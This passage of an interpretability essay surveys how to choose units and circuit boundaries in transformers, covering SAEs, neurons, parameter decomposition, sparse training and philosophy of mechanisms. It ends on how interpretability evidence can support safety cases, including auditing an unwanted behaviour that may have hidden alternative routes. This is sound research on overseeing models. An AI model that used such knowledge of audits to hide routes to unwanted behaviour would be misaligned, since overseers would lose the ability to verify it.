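Nonlinear steps can make some choices of units less arbitrary than others. An MLP block applies its activation function to each neuron separately, and max(0, a + c) doesn't generally equal max(0, a) + max(0, c), so a mixture of neurons isn't interchangeable with a neuron. The residual stream has no such step. Apart from some details of normalisation, we could rotate it and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's outputs. If transformers have natural units, MLP neurons are therefore more promising candidates than the individual dimensions of the stream.

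Filan, Casper and colleagues measured something close to Simon's criterion in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated neurons as nodes and weights as connection strengths, then looked for groups of neurons with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Trained networks typically divided into such groups better than untrained ones, and often better than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training therefore tends to produce some modularity, but a network can be more modular than a random one and still have substantial connections between its modules.

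Weights are also an imperfect measure of interaction. Many components of a transformer share the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are things to represent, so the weight between two components can be large by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Earlier work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Using weights to measure interaction would count these features as interacting, although no signal passed between them. Simon's criterion is about the heat that flows between rooms, so applying it to a network requires measuring how units affect each other on real inputs.

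### Coarse units recur, fine units are specific

A natural part should be involved whenever the model does the same task, and removing it should do less damage to unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and hard versions of ARC, a set of science questions.

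For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. They then computed two quantities:

- Reuse is the average share of a per-example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

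They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They also repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), which scores units with a different backward signal.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
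| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Coarse units recur from example to example but aren't specific to the task. When circuits are found with EAP-IG, ablating a different task's circuit reduces performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Fine units are task-specific, but few of them recur across examples.

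The circuits lack specificity because they share components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using different neurons inside it. At least one of the three shared heads also seems to be general-purpose, since it sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Addition was an exception, which shows that a boundary drawn in coarse units can sometimes isolate a task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition's circuit didn't share with another task's, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

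The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to glaciers, it should matter for a science question about glaciers but not for one about magnets. Its absence from the magnet question's circuit would then be a reason to doubt that "answering science questions" has one circuit, but not that the neuron is a natural unit. Reuse was higher for Boolean logic and the colour task, which fits this reading because their prompts probably vary less in content.

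The indirect object identification (IOI) task shows a different limit of neurons as units. Ablating the neuron-level circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. The known IOI circuit consists of attention heads, which a circuit made only of MLP neurons leaves out.

The last row of the table suggests that fixing the units does not fix the boundary. Two methods that scored the same heads and blocks on the same task produced circuits with a node overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In this study, the choice of method affected a circuit's membership more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks.

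### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers have tried to replace heads and neurons with units learned from the model's activations, because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. It attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

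For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, which makes the dot product of any two directions −0.5. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along each of the others gives −0.5, which an activation function like max(0, x) turns into 0. When two features are active at once, each reads as 0.5, so this works well only if features rarely occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions with much less interference.

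*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along the diagonals of a space with two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the space has a dimension for each. Rotating the axes would separate them. Superposition is a harder problem because no set of perpendicular axes can separate three features in two dimensions.

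A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features by rewriting each activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

f = max(0, W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec f + c.

The entries of f are the SAE's latents, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

so that x̂ stays close to x while few latents are active. The analyst chooses the number of latents and the penalty λ. Some versions, called TopK, keep a fixed number of the largest latents instead of using a penalty.

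Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find canonical units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) defined these as a unique and complete list of atomic features, and tested for them in two ways. In SAE stitching, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE's list had been incomplete. They also trained a meta-SAE on the directions that another SAE had learned, and found that many latents were combinations of others. A latent for Einstein, for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

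The boundaries an analyst can draw around a circuit depend on which list of latents they use. With the large SAE, they have to include or exclude the Einstein latent as a whole, but with the smaller units they could include "scientist" and leave out "Germany".

The list of features an SAE finds also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 latents were trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and several types of SAE, and concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

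Neither result proves that networks lack natural features. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the standard penalty were more stable than TopK ones. The training method must therefore cause some of the disagreement, and a better method might converge on a single list. The dependence on size is harder to attribute to poor training, because even with a perfect procedure the analyst would have to decide whether "Einstein" should be one unit or three. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task, unless someone finds another way to identify canonical units.

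Features also don't solve the problem that Li and Subramani found. When they repeated their tests on Gemma-2-2B with SAE latents as the units, the circuits were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Are neurons legible after all?

SAEs would be unnecessary if neurons were already good units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that they are. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. This estimate is far more favorable than that of a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

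Cammarata argues that most neurons that look polysemantic have grown from one idea into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the grouping was arbitrary. Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, but in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99–100% were.

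Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on how far down the analyst follows weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst could count this as one job with offshoots or as three related jobs, which would change the percentage. Cammarata thinks the exact number matters little compared with why things share a neuron. That is a fair reply to the claim that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, but it is less help to someone drawing a circuit for recognising steam engines, who still has to decide whether to include the Titanic neuron.

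Other work supports parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text.

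Tigges and colleagues identify a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones its output affects, then clustering these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated. Tracing circuits is a better test than looking for a theme in the texts that activate a neuron, but the evidence that neurons are units then already relies on circuits. The number of modes must also depend on how similar two small circuits have to be to count as the same mode.

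Whether a neuron has one job or several can depend on whether we define the job by the neuron's inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its inputs are unrelated, but its output is the same. Judging by outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so circuits can be large even when their neurons are easy to interpret.

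According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the computation in the best models. Most neurons could still be legible if Hilton is right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons do together.

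A more specific reply came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which used the same 2.9% rise in loss as a budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
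| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This undermines the hope that good units alone would make a large model's computation compact. It doesn't show that any neuron lacks a clear function, and a circuit for one behaviour could still be much smaller than the set of neurons that supports all of a model's predictions on a token. The post adds that Tigges and colleagues left out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

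testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants to know which texts the neurons' descriptions came from, and whether they would still hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The same question applies to any claim about natural units. A neuron that has one job on ordinary web text and another on jailbreaks has one job only relative to the web text.

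Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not among MLP neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be natural units, but the connections between them could still be hard to separate because they run through the residual stream.

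### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's weights, including the weights of its attention layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents,

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where each piece reads from one direction, V_c, and writes to another, U_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and a remainder term makes the sum exact.

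For each token in a text, a second network assigns every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m that can take any value from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 has to stay fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. Training looks for subcomponents and importances that satisfy several demands at once:

1. The model's predictions should stay almost the same for random choices of the masks.
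2. They should also stay almost the same for masks that an adversary picks to do the most damage.
3. As few subcomponents as possible should be important on any token.
4. Each subcomponent should be important on as few tokens as possible, which discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs.
5. The remainder should be small.

The adversary makes this stricter than the usual test of a circuit. Suppose two pieces push the answer in opposite directions and cancel out. A test that ablates everything outside the circuit at once would let the analyst omit both, because removing them together changes nothing. VPD counts both as important, because switching off only one would change the answer.

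The masks also discourage the splitting that affects SAEs. Suppose a mechanism adds 3 to some signal, and a decomposition replaces it with two copies, one marked as important in legal texts and the other in medical texts. If only the marked copy runs, the network still adds 3 and the split goes unnoticed. Under VPD the unmarked copy may be on as well, which adds 6 in total and makes the prediction wrong.

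Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of only 205 were important at each token. When they varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate the MLP blocks, used nearly all their latents regardless of how many they had.

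The number of subcomponents stays flat while the analyst's setting changes eightfold, which is the closest thing to a plateau in the evidence on units. This suggests that how finely a model divides depends partly on the model, which work on SAEs had given little reason to expect. But runs with equal counts may still have found different subcomponents, just as two circuits of equal size can have different edges.

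VPD also casts doubt on attention heads as units. One head in the model attends mostly to the previous token, like the previous token heads in the IOI circuit. But the attention to recent tokens came from a pair of subcomponents spread over several heads in the layer, and removing their interaction destroyed that attention in all the heads that had it. A circuit that included only the one head would contain only part of this mechanism.

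The decomposition is far from perfect. The full model's loss was 2.71. Running only the important subcomponents raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The model had reached about the same loss after 8–12% of its training. An adversary with 20 steps to choose the masks did moderate damage, but one with 160 steps made the predictions useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, so somebody has to decide how much robustness is enough. They also chose the form of the subcomponents and the weight of each demand, and aren't confident that these choices are the best.

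VPD's developers acknowledge that it also makes a more basic assumption, that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs. A network without that kind of modularity would have no separable parts to find. Few subcomponents are important for each token in this model, which supports the assumption here. It is not yet known whether it holds as well for models thousands of times larger.

### Boundaries made by training

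Developers can train a network to have natural units instead of searching for them in a finished one. Gao and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero. They then pruned the sparse models and ordinary dense ones to find the smallest circuits that could perform a set of simple tasks. When the models had comparable loss on the training text, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

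*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be interpreted individually, and that this fraction is far larger than in dense models.

A zero weight in a sparse model means the direct connection doesn't exist, and every analyst will agree about that at any threshold and under any method of ablation. In a dense model, an analyst excludes an edge by deciding that its effect is too small to matter. Compiled transformers also had zero weights, but a compiler put them there. In the sparse models, training determined which connections to keep, although the developers chose how many.

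A boundary imposed by developers can be a fact about the network if the finished network's computation follows it. The walls in Simon's building slow the flow of heat even though they are there because an architect wanted them. Training can make boundaries real in this sense, and Filan and colleagues had already found ways to train small networks to be more modular with little loss of accuracy.

The zero weights produced by sparse training rule out most of the places where a boundary could be drawn wrongly, but they don't determine a single boundary for each behaviour. Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by adding more edges, so the remaining effects still seem to vary by degree, and the analyst has to choose a cutoff. A nonzero weight can also belong to several circuits.

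A clean boundary in a sparse model also doesn't show that there is one in the dense models people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations. The training aims for a mixture of sparse and dense layers to still predict text well. An analyst could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to look for its counterpart in the dense one. Good predictions from a mixture of layers show that the two models pass on the same information at each bridge, but between the bridges, the dense layer could still compute its result in a more tangled way than the sparse layer does.

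## Can a boundary depend on our choice of behaviour and still be real?

Even in a sparse model, where missing connections rule out most possible boundaries, researchers can't say what belongs to a circuit until they have chosen a behaviour. Philosophers of mechanism accept that this is true of every mechanism. Craver and colleagues hold that a worm has mechanisms only for particular things it does, such as turning when touched. They argue that even a stopped clock has working parts only because we imagine it running and ask which pieces matter to its running.

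Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, makes a similar point about living things. Biologists identify the parts of an organism by looking at all its characteristic behaviours, but the components of a mechanism by looking at only one behaviour. Some philosophers, whom Kaiser calls antirealists, conclude that mechanisms have no clear boundaries in nature. William Bechtel, for example, argues that scientists impose the boundaries while pursuing particular explanatory interests.

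### Questions and opinions

Choosing the behaviour doesn't by itself make a mechanism's boundary arbitrary. Suppose a hydrologist wants to know which land drains past a certain bridge. Someone has to choose the bridge, and one further upstream would have a smaller drainage basin. But once they have chosen it, the extent of the basin depends on the slope of the ground. If the hydrologist leaves out a valley by mistake, a colleague can put dye in the valley's stream and watch it pass under the bridge. By contrast, astronomers could have grouped the stars into different constellations, and no observation would have shown them to be wrong.

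Choosing a behaviour doesn't make a circuit's boundary less real if circuits are like basins, whose boundaries depend on the question we ask, rather than constellations, whose boundaries depend on convention. Antirealists therefore also need to argue that a circuit's boundary still depends on convention after we have chosen the behaviour.

*Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) examines the view that things belong to the same natural kind if the same sort of mechanism keeps their properties together, so scientists can correct their categories by studying mechanisms. For instance, studies of patients such as Henry Molaison showed that conscious recall of facts and events depends on the medial temporal lobe and that other forms of memory don't, so scientists split the category of memory. Craver argues that scientists rely partly on convention to decide which mechanisms define kinds,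 whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins, and that they can't eliminate it. He therefore doubts that they can settle disagreements about categories objectively by appealing to mechanisms.

### Quarter-neurons

Another argument concerns the parts themselves. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall considers why a neuron releases neurotransmitters when other neurotransmitters reach it. The textbook explanation describes receptors, ion channels and the flow of sodium and calcium. She invents a rival explanation that divides the neuron into four large chunks, from the dendrites to the axon terminal. The incoming neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitters. The account is true and every step is causal,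 but it is plainly a bad explanation. She calls the mistake a carving error. An explanation in terms of atoms would make what she calls a zooming error, because its parts are too small.

Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists' standards don't exclude the quarter-neurons. The quarters pass the test of mutual manipulability, because changing what one quarter does changes whether the neuron releases anything, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes what each quarter does. Requiring parts to have stable properties doesn't exclude them either, because the relevant properties of a quarter-neuron last as long as the neuron's behaviour does. Mechanists could accept only the parts that scientists accept, but then they would just be reporting what scientists do.

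The same mistake is easy to make with a transformer. Suppose we divide GPT-2 small into four slabs of three layers each. The prompt affects what every slab writes, and ablating a slab would normally ruin the answer. If we copy in the whole residual stream from a clean run at the point where it leaves a slab, we restore the answer completely. The four slabs form a perfectly faithful circuit, but we learn almost nothing about IOI from it.

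One reply is that a quarter-neuron contains too much. Craver wanted an explanation to describe every relevant component and nothing else, but a quarter-neuron includes every irrelevant process in that part of the cell. Smaller units can leave those processes out, but this reasoning favours ever smaller units, which leads to the zooming error. Franklin-Hall makes a related complaint about Woodward's theory in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016). She argues that because the theory puts so few constraints on the variables in an explanation, it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or recommends them too strongly.

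Williams and colleagues have a good answer to the problem of levels. Mechanisms are nested, so a neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and have its own mechanism of ion channels. Neither description is more real, and which matters more depends on what the researchers want to do. This answer doesn't help with quarter-neurons, which are a worse way of dividing the cell because they support fewer predictions. Researchers can use the textbook model, but not the model with four chunks, to predict what a drug that blocks sodium channels will do. By that standard, one division can be better than another without being the only correct one.

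Franklin-Hall's argument is also about the choice of units. It doesn't show that convention decides which heads are relevant to IOI once researchers have agreed to use heads as the units.

### When a task is a list of prompts

A task like indirect object identification (IOI) is a label for a set of prompts that somebody wrote. Researchers usually score every edge on each prompt, average the scores and report one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that none of these steps checks whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

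They mixed two tasks on purpose to show what can go wrong. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other was entity binding, in which a prompt says which box each of several objects is in and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges and tested each circuit on both tasks. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

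| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both. Nearly all of its edges (98%) also belong to at least one of the separate circuits, so it looks like two mechanisms joined together. It is as if the hydrologist had asked which land drains past either of two bridges on different rivers, a question whose correct answer is two basins. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

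Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item, and found a circuit for each variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. Some of these failures may be minor, because the team counted any loss of faithfulness larger than the statistical noise as a failure. Others were severe. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit for prompts that ask about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth.

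The positions in between make it hard to count mechanisms, because there is no obvious place where one stops and another begins. Circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. The circuits differ because of how the model works, but whether we call them one mechanism, two or eight depends partly on us, as we would expect from Craver's argument.

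### Letting the circuits sort the prompts

Instead of deciding in advance which prompts belong together, researchers can find a circuit for each prompt and see which circuits are alike. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this for IOI with a method called ACC++, which traces why each attention head attends where it does. Before a final normalisation, a head's attention from token d to token s is

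A = x_dᵀ Ω x_s,

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head. ACC++ works as follows:

1. Split Ω into separate directions by singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces.
2. Treat what each earlier component writes along each direction as a possible signal to the head.
3. Remove the signals one at a time, starting with the one that matters most, until the head's attention to s falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
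4. Repeat this for the heads that sent the signals, working backwards from the output.

The team wrote 3,000 prompts, using 15 wordings and two name orders. The right answer, here Mary, comes first in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and second in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave". They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped.

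In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated somewhat by name order, but the boundary wasn't sharp, and several groups mixed both orders and wordings. These results suggest that "IOI" is too broad a label for GPT-2, and that GPT-2's division doesn't suit the other models. The Gemma result is reassuring about the method because the groups didn't simply reproduce the categories researchers used to write the prompts.

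The split in GPT-2 has independent support. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, also reported differences between the two name orders. When Chen and colleagues banned three important edges, they too could find good circuits only by treating the two name orders separately.

Franco and colleagues traced part of the difference to head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers. When the right answer comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that mark to find it. When the right answer comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. These descriptions are a language model's labels for the signals, so they are only suggestive. But the signals are measurably different, and on one side they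 point in roughly opposite directions.

Whether GPT-2 has one IOI mechanism or two depends on which behaviour we are studying. Someone studying how it copies names could reasonably count one, because the same head does the copying in both cases, but someone studying how it chooses which name to copy should count two. They could disagree about the count while agreeing on every signal the head receives, so the count here is partly a matter of convention, but the facts about what affects what are not.

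Models whose detailed circuits differ may still have something in common when described more coarsely. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared the parts of the activations that six models rely on for IOI. Across the 15 pairs of models, the three strongest correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, versus 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when the prompts were shuffled.

Sorting prompts by their circuits also requires choices. Franco and colleagues got the clearest groups by comparing signals, less clear ones by comparing edges, and the least clear by comparing whole components. They chose their attention threshold by a rule of thumb, and someone has to decide how different two groups must be to count as separate.

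Rai and colleagues tested how far such sorting can be trusted. Their method used each prompt's edge scores, without labels, to divide a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant's prompts. But for the remaining pairs, its groups were no more consistently distinct than random ones. The team also had to set the number of groups by hand when sorting variants of a single task, because the automatic rule produced too many.

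So researchers can already discover that they have mixed very different computations, but they have difficulty establishing smaller differences. The prompts they use also limit what they can find. For example, sorting IOI prompts could never reveal that IOI was the wrong behaviour to study.

### Realism

The most ambitious view of circuits holds that a network contains an explanation that researchers can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the ur-explanation, the ideal account of how the network produces its outputs from the structures it has learned. Most tests of a circuit only check whether it gives the same answers as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. Chen and colleagues' three-edge IOI circuit would probably fail this stricter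 test, because one of its heads seems to do the opposite of its normal job.

Their argument adapts the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Neural networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. It would likewise be a miracle if a researcher's account of a network correctly predicted its activations layer by layer and held up under intervention, yet was far from the ur-explanation.

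This argument supports the existence of structure better than it supports its uniqueness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also defend. If two incompatible accounts predicted the activations equally well, the argument would support both. If no further intervention could distinguish the two accounts, that would be strong evidence against realism. The rival descriptions of the XOR network aren't evidence of this kind, because one more experiment would distinguish them. It would also count against realism if some networks generalised well but nobody could predict their activations with anything much simpler than the network itself.

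Existing circuits fall short of the realists' standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests a reasonable check of whether an explanation matches the network, and the IOI circuit failed all three. They also accept that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's concepts and aims. Someone who wants guarantees about a model, for example, needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it. This is compatible with realism if aims determine only how much of the ur-explanation to report, not what it contains. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the ur-explanation relative to a set of inputs, so realists also have to choose their prompts.

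### Realism relative to a phenomenon

A more modest realist says that there may be no single best account of the whole network, but that once researchers have chosen the prompts and what to measure, which components are relevant is a fact about the network. The drainage basin works this way, and Craver and colleagues say something similar about worms. This view explains how GPT-2 can have different circuits for the two name orders without either being a mistake.

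Compiled transformers show that this view can be true of a network, since each has a correct circuit once researchers fix the ablation method.

The view would fail for a trained model if researchers fixed the prompts, units and ablation method, measured every effect precisely, and still found incompatible boundaries with equal support. Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits with few shared edges aren't a clear example, because repeated searches gave more similar circuits when those circuits had to match more of the model's predictions. A gradual decline in effect sizes is a more serious threat, because even with perfect measurement we wouldn't know where to draw the boundary.

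### Real patterns and robustness

If boundaries can be more or less sharp, perhaps they can also be more or less real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if recognising it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, and make predictions from that description. William Wimsatt emphasised robustness, meaning that several independent methods detect the same thing. Together, these ideas suggest that a circuit's boundary is real to the degree that independent methods agree on it and it helps us make predictions.

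The main groups of heads in the IOI circuit do well by this standard. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* found features that correspond to the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads, all of which Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. Makou and colleagues compared circuits from EAP-IG and ACDC and found that exact lists of edges do much worse.

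*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the choice of units as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across conditions. What stays the same may be more abstract than the units researchers started with. For instance, individual sparse autoencoder features can differ between training runs while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same.

Franklin-Hall objects that no instrument detects parts as such. An electron microscope shows how dense a cell is in different places, and a scientist then divides the picture into parts. Circuit-discovery algorithms do return a boundary, so their agreement is some evidence that the boundary is real. But if they all start from attention heads, their agreement can't show that heads are the right units. The agreement on IOI's main groups is stronger evidence because the two methods used different units.

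The methods also have to be independent. EAP and EAP-IG both estimate effects from the gradient of the output, so they may share the same errors. If methods that work in different ways agreed no more often than chance, or agreed just as often on networks with random weights, there would be little reason to call the boundary real. A boundary's failure to help predict the results of new interventions would also count against it.

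This view fits the current evidence better than a simple yes or no, because agreement is good for some groups of heads and poor for many edges.

### Pragmatism

Pragmatists such as Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and want researchers to judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention in different contexts. Researchers worry when sparse autoencoders of different sizes find different features, but Williams and colleagues point out that this is a problem only if one list of features has to be correct. Someone who wants to steer a model away from science might need only a single feature for scientists, while someone studying how it answers questions about Einstein might need several narrower ones.

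Pragmatists still have to explain why some tools keep working when others stop. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps matched an algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) almost perfectly, but did badly on names they hadn't been trained on. A pragmatist can call the maps bad tools, but the reason they failed has to do with how the network computes. A pragmatist who accepts that holds a view close to Dennett's.

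Anyone who rejects the idea of a single best decomposition would be wrong if one turned out to be best for every purpose. Suppose the units that gave the best predictions on new prompts were also the best for controlling a model's outputs and for detecting deception. Researchers' aims would then no longer explain why those units were the right choice, and the obvious explanation would be the network's structure.

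## What can safety assurance rest on if circuit boundaries are partly chosen?

A developer that wants to release a powerful model has to argue that the model is safe enough for its intended use. A safety case sets out that argument, with evidence for each step. Interpretability can supply some of the evidence even if circuit boundaries are partly arbitrary, because many steps don't depend on where a circuit ends.

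### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a model sometimes does something unwanted, and an auditor has studied its internals. The auditor might want to make any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What has to be true of the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| This component contributes to the behaviour | Ablating or patching it changes how often the behaviour occurs | Nothing |
| This internal signal predicts the behaviour | The signal is present before the behaviour and absent otherwise, on new inputs | Nothing |
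| Removing these parts removes the behaviour | The behaviour stops, and searches find no way for it to return | Every route to the behaviour passes through at least one of the parts |
| Nothing else in the model produces it | Every other possible route has been ruled out | Every route lies wholly inside the parts |

For example, a model might have two routes to the behaviour. One needs components a, b and c, and the other needs c, d and e. If the model normally uses the first route, an auditor can show that a contributes, or that a signal in b predicts the behaviour, without knowing about d. Removing c stops the behaviour because both routes need it. But it would be false to say that nothing outside {a, b, c} produces the behaviour.

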